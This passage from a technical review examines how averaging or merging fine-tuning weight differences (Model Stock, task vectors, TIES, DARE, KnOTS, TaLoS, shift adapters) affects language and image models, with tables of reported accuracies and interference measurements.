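In a cleaner test of this, *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) fine-tuned 50 CLIP models on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. Within each layer, all 50 deltas had almost the same length and every pair was at almost the same angle, so the idealised geometry above fits them very well. The researchers used the average of all 50 as the centre and measured how far other models were from it.

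| Model | Distance from the centre | ImageNet | Five shifted image sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 13.1 | 79.72% | 46.37% |
| Average of 2 | 9.2 | 80.24% | 47.76% |
| Average of 3 | 7.4 | 80.35% | 48.18% |
| Average of 5 | 5.6 | 80.47% | 48.53% |
| Average of 50 | 0 (by definition) | 80.59% | 48.85% |

The distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, as expected if each model is the centre plus independent noise. Most of the gain in ImageNet accuracy came from the second model. Jang and colleagues also averaged models from 20 seeds for each of several training settings, then mixed pairs of those averages. This gave no further improvement, which suggests the benefit came mainly from removing random variation rather than combining different settings.

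Their method, Model Stock, estimates the centre from only a few models by moving the average back towards the starting weights. In terms of deltas, it applies the average with the coefficient

t = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For two models, this raised accuracy on the shifted image sets from 47.8% to 50.4% and barely changed accuracy on ImageNet.

This formula and task arithmetic scale the average in opposite directions. For eight orthogonal deltas, the formula sets t = 0 and discards them all as noise. For eight nearly orthogonal task vectors, the coefficients that often worked best for Ilharco and colleagues amount to applying the average with λ between 2.4 and 4. Each rule suits its own case, because only the shared part of the deltas is useful in Model Stock, while in multi-task addition each private part is a skill worth keeping. Deltas for one behaviour from several datasets probably fall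 between these cases, and their cosines alone aren't enough to choose between the rules.

In the closest parallel for language models, *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 36 text datasets. They grouped the models for 12 of those datasets by the cosine similarity of their task vectors, and 98% of the models fell into a cluster with others for the same dataset.

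Weights between models in a cluster also worked well. Gueta and colleagues took five models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and mixed their weights in random proportions. The mixtures had a lower loss than the original models in 88% of comparisons. But moving the weights outside the group, past one model and away from another, soon gave poor performance. The researchers describe the region as having a flat base and steep cliffs.

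They also tested an average of models trained on different datasets as a starting point for further training. For each of 12 target datasets, they left out the models trained on it, averaged the others, and fine-tuned only a small subset of the weights. This beat starting from the original RoBERTa on nine datasets, matched it on two and did worse on one. The average gain was 3.06 points according to the abstract and 4.04 according to the main text, and it exceeded 10 points with only 1,000 training examples.

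In each of these three successful studies, all the models started from the same weights, and their average lay among models that already worked. In the soups and Model Stock, the models also learned the same task. Where the tasks differed, Gueta and colleagues trained a new output layer on top of each model before measuring its loss, so the averaged weights only had to supply useful features, not perform the tasks themselves.

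Averaging fine-tuned models gives weights that lie between those models, but a global centroid edit often does not. Subtracting the average delta moves the weights away from all the fine-tuned models. Raising λ can move the weights past those models, and adding the average delta to a different model produces weights that none of the training runs explored. Good results from averaging fine-tuned models are therefore weak evidence that their average delta is safe to use as an edit in these cases.

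### Directions from thousands of image adapters

With enough adapters, the noise problem should be much smaller. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) built a dataset of over 60,000 versions of one image generator, each fine-tuned to depict a different person. It models their weights as a subspace, called weights2weights, and finds linear directions in that subspace that change a single attribute of the person, for example by adding a beard.

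In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) returned to this population of 64,974 LoRA adapters with labels for facial attributes. They used about 5,734 of them to train a neural network that compresses an adapter into a code and reconstructs it. They then found the direction in the code that best predicted each attribute and moved adapters along it.

Adding glasses and changing a face from feminine to masculine worked cleanly. Baldness also worked, although only 2.5% of the adapters had that label. The grey hair edit produced a milder change, and the "Oval Face" edit had almost no effect. Edits were generally better when the direction was better at separating held-out adapters with the attribute from those without it. Grävinghoff and colleagues note that some of the labels record annotators' judgements rather than observable facts. This may be why face shape was harder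 to edit than glasses, though they did not test this.

These directions are more refined than a centroid edit because ridge regression, unlike subtracting one group's average from another's, can account for other differences among the adapters. But the data did not fully determine them, since the code has 79,872 numbers and there were fewer than 6,000 adapters, so many different directions fit the labels equally well. The scores on held-out adapters are also somewhat optimistic, because adapters depicting the same person can appear in both the training and held-out sets.

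Editing did not require the compression. The same regression on the raw adapter weights, which are the entries of A and B rather than of their products, produced a similar change from a full head of hair to baldness. Linear edits worked on these entries, which suggests that adapters from a single training recipe can have factors consistent enough for arithmetic. This consistency can't be assumed for adapters from different sources.

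Grävinghoff and colleagues also tried to generate new people. The simplest method drew each number in the code independently, with the mean and spread it had across the training adapters. The faces were well formed but nearly identical, like small variations on an average person. Drawing along the code's principal components, which preserves how the numbers vary together, brought back differences in gender, age and hair. Although this was random sampling in a learned code rather than averaging of weights, it illustrates how an output can be plausible and still lose what distinguishes the individual cases. Taking the midpoint between two people's codes similarly produced a clean blend that matched neither person.

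Raw adapter weights were sensitive to noise. When the researchers added random noise with three-quarters of the population's spread, most faces turned into texture. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, random weights scattered around the centre were about as accurate as fine-tuned ones. The harm from a noisy average therefore depends a lot on the model, and an editor can't assume it is small.

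### What tests on language models show

Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a language model, supplies a related argument against relying on an average. In Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, each edit starts from a gradient that indicates how the output of one layer should change to make the new fact more likely. The researchers split this gradient into two parts:

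v_i = μ + ζ_i

Here μ is the mean over all edits, and ζ_i is the direction specific to edit i. The ζ_i average to zero, so μ contains only the tendency the edits share.

Several recent editing methods subtract a running estimate of μ and then rescale what remains. Ma and colleagues tested this step in a series of 20,000 edits to Mistral, a 7-billion-weight model. Their method got 78.9% of the new facts right with the step and 39.1% without it, which was the same as before any editing.

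A centroid edit does the reverse and keeps only the mean. The comparison is limited because these gradients are for unrelated facts, where a common direction is of little use, while deltas for one trait may share the direction the editor wants. Removing the step also removed the rescaling, so the drop of nearly 40 points does not measure the harm done by the mean alone.

In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) divided 5,000 factual edits to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, among 10 clients, such as hospitals that cannot share their data. Each client computed its own weight change, and a server merged the finished changes. The edits succeeded for 97.1% of the facts when they were all made in one place, but for only 79.7% when the clients' changes were merged. Accuracy on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. Both losses grew with the number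 of clients.

The merge was a weighted average, but the weights were matrices designed for a different editing method. Sugawara and Okada trace both losses to that mismatch, and a merging rule that fits the editing method recovered most of the lost success. They also prove that a plain average would have protected the unrelated knowledge in the ideal case where each client's change leaves it untouched. The proof does not cover whether the edits would succeed, and a plain average over 10 clients would cut each client's change to a tenth of its size. The experiment is evidence that merging can spoil edits that work separately, but it does not show that averaging is always the cause.

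There seems to be no published experiment that averages many deltas for one behaviour of a language model and compares the result with the individual deltas. The conclusion that such an edit will often be weak or unreliable is therefore inferred from the geometry, from image models and from factual edits. It is mathematically certain that opposite deltas cancel and that averaging LoRA factors is not the same as averaging edits. But nobody seems to have measured how often the deltas for a trait such as sycophancy, trained on different datasets, are opposed, unrelated or closely aligned.

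## How the effect of one edit depends on the input and prompt format

A global centroid edit applies the same weight change to every prompt, so even a well-chosen average of deltas might suit some prompts and not others. Experiments from 2026 partly support this concern. Interference between two edits depends heavily on the kind of prompt and its format, but a LoRA adapter keeps most of its benefit on a task when it adds exactly the same vector for every input.

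### Shared and input-specific components

Suppose an edit changes one weight matrix from W to W + ΔW. The matrix receives activations z(x), which depend on the input x, so the edit adds ΔW·z(x) to its output. Let μ be the average of z(x) over some set of inputs. Then

ΔW·z(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)

The *shared component*, ΔWμ, is the same for every input in the set. The *input-specific component*, ΔW(z(x) − μ), varies by input and averages to zero across the set.

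The three-weight model from the first section shows how much the balance can differ between edits. The table compares its original edit with a second, invented one:

| Input | Effect of the edit (0.20, 0, −0.40) | Effect of the edit (0.30, 0.30, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| (1, 1, 0) | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | +0.30 |
| Average (shared component) | 0 | +0.50 |

The original edit has no shared component on these inputs, so replacing it with its average effect would be the same as not editing the model. The invented edit's effect is mostly shared across them, and adding a constant 0.50 would come within 0.20 of its true effect on every input.

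The split also depends on the choice of inputs. The original edit has a shared component of +0.10 for the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but −0.30 for (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The same weight change can therefore raise the output on average for one kind of prompt and lower it for another.

### Measuring interference on different prompts

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how the interference between two task vectors changes with the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with LoRA on mathematics, code, general instructions and safety data, using three random seeds for each task. They then added two task vectors at a time, with separate coefficients α and β. Each coefficient took seven values from 0 to 1.2, giving a 7 × 7 grid of models. Interference is possible only at the 36 points where both coefficients are above zero.

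A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues recorded the scores for the first token of the answer. If s(α, β) is the score of a token with both task vectors added, the prediction without interference is

s_add = s(α, 0) + s(0, β) − s(0, 0)

For example, suppose a token's score is 1.0 in the original model, 1.5 with the code vector and 0.8 with the safety vector. The predicted score with both vectors is 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. This prediction uses each edit's measured output at the same coefficient as in the combination, so an edit whose effect isn't proportional to its coefficient doesn't count as interference.

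To compare two sets of probabilities, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and grows as they differ. The *interaction ratio* is

R = (average divergence between the combined model and the prediction) / (average divergence between the combined model and the original model)

This ratio compares the unpredicted part of the change with the total change. A ratio of 0 means the two effects add exactly. Zhu and colleagues also rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, since a short vector could look harmless just because it hardly changes the model.

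### Code prompts and math prompts

The main comparison is between two pairs of task vectors that share the same code vector. The table gives the interaction ratios for the 1.5-billion-weight model, with 60 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Code + math | Code + safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 points |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 points |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 points |
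| Math | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 points |

On code prompts, the safety vector interfered with the code vector much more than the math vector did. On math prompts, the safety-code and math-code pairs had almost the same ratio, so testing the combined models only on math would not reveal this difference.

The math result needs some care because the ratio of unpredicted to total change doesn't show a difference in absolute size. The unpredicted part was about 2.4 times as large for code + safety as for code + math, but the total change was also about 2.3 times as large, so the ratio barely differed. The result also covers only the first token. When Zhu and colleagues scored whole reference answers to a public set of math problems, they found a difference of 1.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

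The difference on code prompts also appeared in other models, at 6.2 points in Qwen 0.5B, 9.5 in Qwen 7B and 4.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. Full fine-tuning of the smallest model gave a difference of 4.4 points, so the effect is not specific to LoRA.

Adding summarisation and English-to-French translation tasks widened the range further. For the combined safety and translation vectors in one model, the interaction ratio (the share of the combined effect that cannot be predicted from the separate edits) was 3.8% on math prompts and 38.7% on summarisation prompts, a tenfold difference.

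### Predicting which pairs will interfere

Before training those two extra adapters, Zhu and colleagues predicted that each would interfere more with safety and general instructions than with math. Comparing each of the four pairs expected to have high interference with each of the two expected to have low interference gives eight comparisons, and all eight came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt. Summaries of the weights and of the training data failed to predict the results for new pairs, which suggests that it will be hard to tell from the weights alone which deltas will combine well.

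The eight correct predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the comparisons reuse the same adapters. The predictions amount to sorting the four earlier tasks into expected levels of interference, and there are only 12 ways to do that. Only the predicted sorting gets all eight comparisons right, so the exact p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, which is the lowest this experiment could have given.

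The predictions also worked only for some types of prompt. They were right in all eight comparisons on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but in only four of eight on code prompts and three of eight on math prompts. A forecast of average interference is therefore not much help to someone whose users mostly ask about code.

Pairs of code vectors from different random seeds had an average ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, higher than for code and safety vectors, although Zhu and colleagues had expected them to add almost perfectly. Combining a code vector with a random vector of the same length gave a ratio of at most 0.5%.

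A confound in the test weakens this result as evidence against averaging deltas for one behaviour. Adding two similar vectors at full strength moves the model about twice as far in the same direction. If the first vector has already made the right token very likely, the second can't raise its probability by as much again, and the measure counts the shortfall as interference. An average with λ = 1 applies only half of each vector, so it doesn't have this problem. The reported ratio is averaged over the whole grid, where most points move the model further than that.

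### The same prompts in three formats

The format of a prompt mattered as much as its topic. Zhu and colleagues took 60 programming problems from public benchmarks and presented them in three ways: as plain text, in the Alpaca template (a fixed instruction layout that they had used in training), and in ChatML, Qwen's own chat format, which they had not used in training. The table shows how much higher the interaction ratio was for code + safety than for code + math:

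| Format of the 60 code prompts | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.9 points | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca template, used in training | 0.3 points | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| ChatML, not used in training | 12.5 points | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The difference almost vanished with the training template. ChatML had the opposite effect, although it had been predicted to do the same. The drop therefore does not come from chat formatting in general.

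The companion study *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) traced the drop to the ratio's denominator, the total change in the output. Both adapters had learned to respond to the training template, so the total change grew about 13-fold when the template was present, while the unpredicted part did not shrink. Two other instruction templates had a similar effect, but a meaningless prefix of the same length did not.

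The interference therefore remains in the training template, but it is much smaller than the intended change. This may be good enough for a user who always uses that template. It is riskier for a developer to test a combined model in that template and then release it to people who write prompts in other formats.

The template doesn't guarantee a low ratio either. When Zhu combined six task vectors instead of two, the ratio with the same template rose from 0.003 to 0.82. The format effect also depends on the model. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the template only roughly halved the ratio.

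### Does the interference matter for the finished answer?

A combined model can perform badly even when its interaction ratio is low. In Zhu's experiment with six task vectors and a coefficient of 1.5, the model's average score on code fell from about 0.91 to 0.42. If interference had caused this drop, removing it should have helped. Zhu subtracted the unpredicted part of the activations while the model ran, leaving only the sum of the separate effects. Doing this at the last layer left the code score unchanged, and doing it at earlier layers did not repair the model either.

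The six large edits damaged the model because their separate effects added up to too large a change, even where they added exactly as predicted. A centroid edit with a large coefficient can therefore damage the model even without interference.

Tests of whether the generated programs worked were inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues measured pass@1, the share of programming problems that a model solves on its first attempt, and used those scores to compute the interference between the two task vectors. The difference in interference between the pairs was 4.1 points on one benchmark (interval −2.4 to 12.6) and −0.1 points on the other (interval −2.7 to 2.4). They describe such benchmarks as unable to detect the interference, but the results would look much the same if interference on the first token made little difference to the finished program.

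### When one vector works for every input

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much a single adapter's effect needs to vary. They trained LoRA adapters on 18 language models, with up to 27 billion weights, for 17 tasks and nine behaviours. The tasks were mostly classification and multiple-choice questions. The behaviours included four traits, such as answering like a pirate, and three transformations, such as copying the input. The other two, a letter cipher and a table that assigned a word to each first letter, were arbitrary mappings that no model could have learned beforehand.

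After training, they computed ΔWμ for each adapted matrix, with μ taken from held-out inputs. In one test, the adapter added only this constant vector, whatever the input. In the other, they subtracted the constant and kept only the part that varied. The table shows how much of the adapter's original gain remained:

| What the adapter had learned | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
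|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Four traits | 88% | 33% |
| Three transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Letter cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

Across all nine behaviours, the shared component alone kept 86% of the gain. For the two arbitrary mappings it kept 74%.

Most surprisingly, a constant vector kept nearly all of the gain on copying, a transformation task whose correct output differs for every input. The model could already copy text, so the vector only had to trigger copying, and the unchanged layers handled the part that depends on the input. Performance fell most on the lookup table because the adapter also had to supply the table's contents.

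On the 17 tasks, the two percentages add up to well over 100, so either component alone can often produce most of the gain. Two other ways of removing the shared component preserved even more of the gain, 75% and 84%. The shared component is therefore usually enough for these tasks, but the adapter doesn't always depend on it.

Gröger and colleagues also report that an adapter moves the activations in nearly the same direction for every input of a task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the shared direction. But adapters with random weights scored 0.84, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The inputs to each matrix are probably so similar that almost any weight change moves the activations in a similar direction for all of them. The tests that removed one component are much more informative because they measured what the model could still do.

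Most of these results concern LoRA. With full fine-tuning of the same matrices, the shared component alone kept 69% of the gain on traits (87% with LoRA) and 54% on the arbitrary mappings (79% with LoRA). The effect of task vectors from full fine-tuning may therefore depend somewhat more on the input.

### Training the constant directly

If a constant is enough, it can be trained directly instead of being extracted from a whole trained adapter. Gröger and colleagues trained a *shift adapter*, which adds a learned vector after each layer. Each layer's vector is the same for every input and every position in the text. On the 17 tasks, the shift adapter reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unedited models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million.

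On average, each shift raised accuracy on its own task by 12.4 points and lowered it on the other 16 tasks by 0.4 points, the same drop as from a random vector of equal length. An average this close to zero could hide gains and losses on individual tasks, but it shows that an edit applied to every input does not necessarily reduce accuracy across tasks.

A constant can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Shift adapters stayed near chance (33%) on a task that required counting vowels, while larger LoRA adapters exceeded 50% on the two models tested. An early checkpoint of OLMo 2 shows the same limit. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make it answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but the shared component alone produced none of these scripts. After 105 billion tokens, the shared component alone produced 37 to 40 scripts.

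This limit probably matters less for character traits. Perin and colleagues brought out evil, hallucination and sycophancy in Llama with prompts alone, so the model was already capable of these behaviours. One edit for all inputs could plausibly be enough to bring them out or suppress them.

### Learned and extracted directions

That a good constant exists doesn't mean that averaging will find it. Gröger and colleagues compared learned shifts with vectors extracted from activations, using AxBench, an existing benchmark of 500 concepts that a model should work into its answers. The extracted vector was the average activation over 48 examples of the concept minus the average over 64 examples without it. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one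 of them is low. The results are for Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights:

| Edit | Overall | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 |
| Trained shift | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 |
| LoRA | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 |

The mean-difference vector and the trained shift are the same kind of edit, one constant vector per layer, but the trained shift scored four times as high. With the mean-difference vector, the model answered the question but usually left out the concept. Doubling the chosen coefficient made the text incoherent and lowered the score to 0.017.

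Extracted vectors work much better for some behaviours than for others. In another of Gröger and colleagues' tests, the extracted vectors were almost as good as trained shifts at making a model answer in bullet points, but they hardly worked for making it answer in French. Perin and colleagues' steering vectors also worked well for making Qwen sycophantic.

A difference between two averages of activations resembles the two-group version of a centroid edit, but centroid edits don't necessarily fail in the same way. An extracted vector records how activations differ between two sets of text and hasn't been optimised to change what the model writes. Each delta in a centroid edit comes from a model trained towards a behaviour, which makes it a better starting point, although averaging can still spoil it.

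In a small experiment, Gröger and colleagues trained three shift adapters for the same trait, each on a different set of eight examples, and repeated this for four models. A single shift achieved 47% of the gain from a shift trained on 80 examples, while the average of the three achieved 59%. Rescaling a single shift to the length of the average gave only 50%, so most of the improvement came from a better direction. Averaging made almost no difference for transformations and slightly worsened the lookup table, where each shift had stored different entries. Averages of shifts for different behaviours did worse than the unedited model.

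This fits the geometry of averaging, but the experiment used only three vectors, all trained the same way, while a centroid edit may combine many deltas from quite different sources.

### How far a direction can be off

Gröger and colleagues also rotated trained shifts away from their original direction, keeping the length the same, to see how precise the direction has to be:

| Behaviours | Rotated towards | 90% of the gain remains up to | Half remains up to |
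|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | A random direction | 34° | 50° |
| Four traits | A random direction | 31° | 44° |
| Four traits | Another trait's shift | 13° | 26° |

A shift can be quite inaccurate and still work if the error is random, but an error in the direction of another trait does much more harm. So if two edits are at the same angle from the intended direction, the one mixed with another behaviour may fail while the one with only random error still works fairly well.

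These angles are between activation vectors, so they don't limit the angle between an averaged weight difference and the individual differences that went into it. For example, two edits to a single output, ΔW₁ = (1, 0) and ΔW₂ = (0, 1), are at right angles. If the average input is μ = (1, 1), each edit has a shared component of 1. Their average is about 30% shorter than either edit but has the same shared component.

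Conversely, nearly identical weight differences can have opposite shared components. The edits (1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but for the same average input their shared components are +0.1 and −0.1, so averaging the edits cancels the shared component completely.

An editor who has the deltas can check for this without training anything by running the starting model on sample prompts, recording μ at each edited matrix, and comparing ΔWμ across the deltas. This comparison captures only the immediate effect at each matrix, since an edit in one layer also changes the inputs to later layers. It would still reflect the model's behaviour more closely than a cosine between weights.

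### Why both sets of results can be true

Gröger and colleagues measured how well one adapter works on its own task when it treats every input alike. Zhu and colleagues' interaction ratio measures how much the combined effect of two task vectors differs from the sum of their separate effects. The ratio can't be calculated for a single edit, and a high ratio doesn't mean that either edit needs to vary with the input.

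Even two constant shifts can interfere with each other. Their vectors add exactly at the layer where they enter, but the later layers are non-linear and combine the shifts with activations that differ from prompt to prompt. Their combined effect can therefore be predictable on math prompts but not on code prompts.

"Shared" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments, because Gröger and colleagues estimated μ separately for each benchmark, from inputs of the same kind and in the same format. In the three-weight model, one edit had a shared component of +0.10 on one set of inputs and −0.30 on another. An adapter could likewise push all film reviews in one direction and all programming questions in another, and a constant would seem sufficient for each group on its own.

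The constant also depends on where in the prompt μ is taken. The shared component kept 87% of the gain on traits when it was taken at the last token of the prompt, but only 55% when it was averaged over the whole prompt. Adapters also seem to have most of their effect while the model reads the prompt. On six tasks and behaviours, adapters that were active only during the prompt kept 83% of their gain, compared with 12% for those active only during the answer. A change of template may therefore alter both the effect of a single edit and the interference between two.

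These results suggest that a single weight change could in principle edit one character trait across all prompts, at least when the prompts resemble those used in training. Neither study measured whether the trait would change by a similar amount in a plain question, a long chat and a coding task, and neither averaged full weight differences for one behaviour.

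## Merging methods that reduce conflict between weight differences

An average of weight differences can be too small in magnitude, lose changes that cancel out, or consist mostly of an unwanted component that the differences share. Researchers have proposed merging methods that address each problem, but they usually want one model that scores well on several benchmark tasks, so most of their evidence concerns accuracy. Making a chat model less sycophantic is a different problem, and the closest test of any of these methods was on toxic text.

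### TIES: one sign for each weight

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, trace the weakness of plain averages to two causes. A weight that matters to one model may hardly have moved in the others, so their near-zero entries dilute the change. Or several models may move the same weight in opposite directions. TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") deals with both:

1. *Trim.* In each delta, keep the largest entries, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
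2. *Elect.* For each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. *Merge.* For each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have this sign.

The user then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the starting model. Here is the procedure on three deltas with four weights, keeping the two largest entries of each:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
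| τ₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| τ₂ | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| τ₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| τ₁ trimmed | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| τ₂ trimmed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| τ₃ trimmed | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Elected sign | + | none | + | + |
| TIES result | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Weight 4 matters only to the third model, and TIES keeps that model's full change, while the plain average cuts it to a third. However, the first and third models lowered weight 3, and the second raised it by more than their combined decrease, so TIES applies the full +0.9, the opposite of the change the first and third models learned. The TIES edit is 2.8 times as long as the plain average and longer than any of the three deltas.

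Yadav and colleagues merged T5 models for seven language tasks and CLIP models for eight image tasks, tuning λ on held-out data for task arithmetic and TIES:

| Model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| T5-Large | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 | 90.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 94.2 |

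The first two methods differ only in the coefficient that scales the average, and in every row changing that coefficient raised the score by more than TIES then added. Without held-out data, TIES with fixed settings scored 3.5 points below task arithmetic on T5-Base. When Yadav and colleagues removed one step at a time on the same model, skipping the sign election lowered the score by 1.4 points and fixing λ at 1 lowered it by 2.5.

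One of their smaller tests is close to a global centroid edit. They merged ten public BERT models that other people had fine-tuned for the same task. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the plain average scored 59.9, task arithmetic 71.8 and TIES 72.2. On a paraphrase task the scores were 78.2, 86.0 and 86.8. Signs conflicted even between models for the same task, but resolving the conflicts added less than a point once the scale was right. (They don't give the scores of the ten individual models, so the test can't tell us whether merging was worthwhile.)

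Choosing better signs could improve the merged model much more. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven test tasks together, the merged score rose from 66.4 to 72.0. But the jointly trained model scored 73.1, so anyone who has it doesn't need the merge.

### DARE: dropping entries at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, start from the observation that most of a delta is redundant. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. For an entry δ, the expected value afterwards is

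p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ

The expected delta is therefore unchanged, and so is the expected output of any single layer that only multiplies and adds. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.002 becomes 0.02 one time in ten and zero otherwise. Tang and colleagues later analysed this deletion case as random noise added to the delta.

Language models tolerate a lot of this noise. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the entries with little loss in performance, and up to 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Without rescaling, dropping even 30 or 40% of the entries noticeably lowered performance. DARE also works only when the deltas are small. Ordinary fine-tuning changed most weights by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining can change them by around 0.03, and DARE failed in that case.

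DARE is meant to help with merging by making the deltas sparse, so that they overlap less often. With p = 0.9, two deltas both keep their entry for a given weight only 1% of the time. But DARE also leaves the expected sum of the deltas unchanged. If one delta raises a thousand weights by 0.002 and another lowers the same weights by 0.002, DARE leaves about 90 weights raised by 0.02 and about 90 lowered by 0.02. The opposing changes now fall on different weights, but their effects will still mostly cancel when a layer adds them up.

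Yu and colleagues report that a merged instruction-following and mathematics model did 3.18% better on school mathematics than the mathematics model alone. This shows a benefit from merging, but it doesn't separate DARE's contribution from that of plain task arithmetic.

### KnOTS: LoRA updates in a shared basis

TIES compares deltas weight by weight, which makes sense only if a given weight has a similar role in each. That may not be true of LoRA updates. *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) identifies misaligned parameters as one cause of interference between adapters and the merged adapter's limited capacity as another.

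KnOTS, which George Stoica and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses the misalignment. It places the full updates (the products BA) side by side and applies one singular value decomposition to all of them:

[ΔW₁ … ΔW_k] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ … V_kᵀ]

The updates now share the same output directions, U, and strengths, Σ, and differ only in their V matrices. The user merges the V matrices and multiplies the result by UΣ to get back to ordinary weights.

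For example, the updates (3, 1) and (1, 3) to a pair of weights have only positive entries, so TIES would find no conflict between them. The decomposition gives the shared directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first update is 2 units of (1, 1) plus 1 unit of (1, −1), and the second is 2 units of (1, 1) minus 1 unit of (1, −1). The updates therefore agree along (1, 1) and disagree along (1, −1).

The change of basis doesn't affect a plain average, though, because averaging the V matrices and multiplying by UΣ gives exactly the average of the original updates. KnOTS can change the result only when combined with a step that treats entries differently according to size or sign, such as the trimming and sign election in TIES.

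### TaLoS: training deltas that conflict less

The methods so far are applied to deltas after fine-tuning. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) change the fine-tuning itself so that the deltas overlap less in their effects. Measuring this overlap directly requires data from the other tasks, which someone training independently may not have.

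In pretrained models, weights that hardly affect the output on one task tend to hardly affect it on others. TaLoS, a method from Iurada and colleagues, relies on this pattern. When they used one task's data to find the 10% least sensitive weights and set them to zero, the models also kept their accuracy on the other tasks. TaLoS measures sensitivity by the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities, freezes the most sensitive 90–99% of the weights, and fine-tunes the rest. Although each of the remaining weights has little effect by itself, the model can still learn the task by changing many of them.

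Iurada and colleagues also ran TIES and DARE on the same tasks. These are the average accuracies after adding the task vectors:

| Model | Unedited | Ordinary task vectors | TIES | DARE | TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.7% | 71.3% | 74.8% | 70.9% | 79.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 72.9% | 77.1% | 73.1% | 82.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.5% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| T5-Small | 55.7% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
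| T5-Base | 53.5% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 75.9% |
| T5-Large | 51.7% | 75.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 79.1% |

On image tasks, TaLoS scored 2 to 10 points higher than ordinary task vectors. On T5, the gains were 0, 1.7 and 3.7 points. TIES improved results for every CLIP model but worsened them for every T5 model. DARE stayed within about a point of plain addition throughout, which is unsurprising because it leaves the expected sum unchanged.

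Subtraction gave an even sharper split between images and language. The table shows the accuracy left on the subtracted task, so lower is better:

| Model | Unedited | Ordinary task vectors | TIES | DARE | TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.7% | 24.0% | 21.9% | 25.0% | 11.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 22.2% | 10.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% | 20.9% | 10.7% |
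| T5-Small | 55.7% | 43.1% | 55.0% | 42.5% | 39.6% |
| T5-Base | 53.5% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 38.5% |
| T5-Large | 51.7% | 41.5% | 46.2% | 41.3% | 37.2% |

In CLIP, TaLoS roughly halved the remaining accuracy on the target task, about the same as tangent-space training. In T5, it removed only 2 to 4 points more than ordinary subtraction. The rule allowed a 5% loss on the control task, but T5's control accuracy fell by less than one point with every method, so the limit doesn't explain why so much of the target skill remained.

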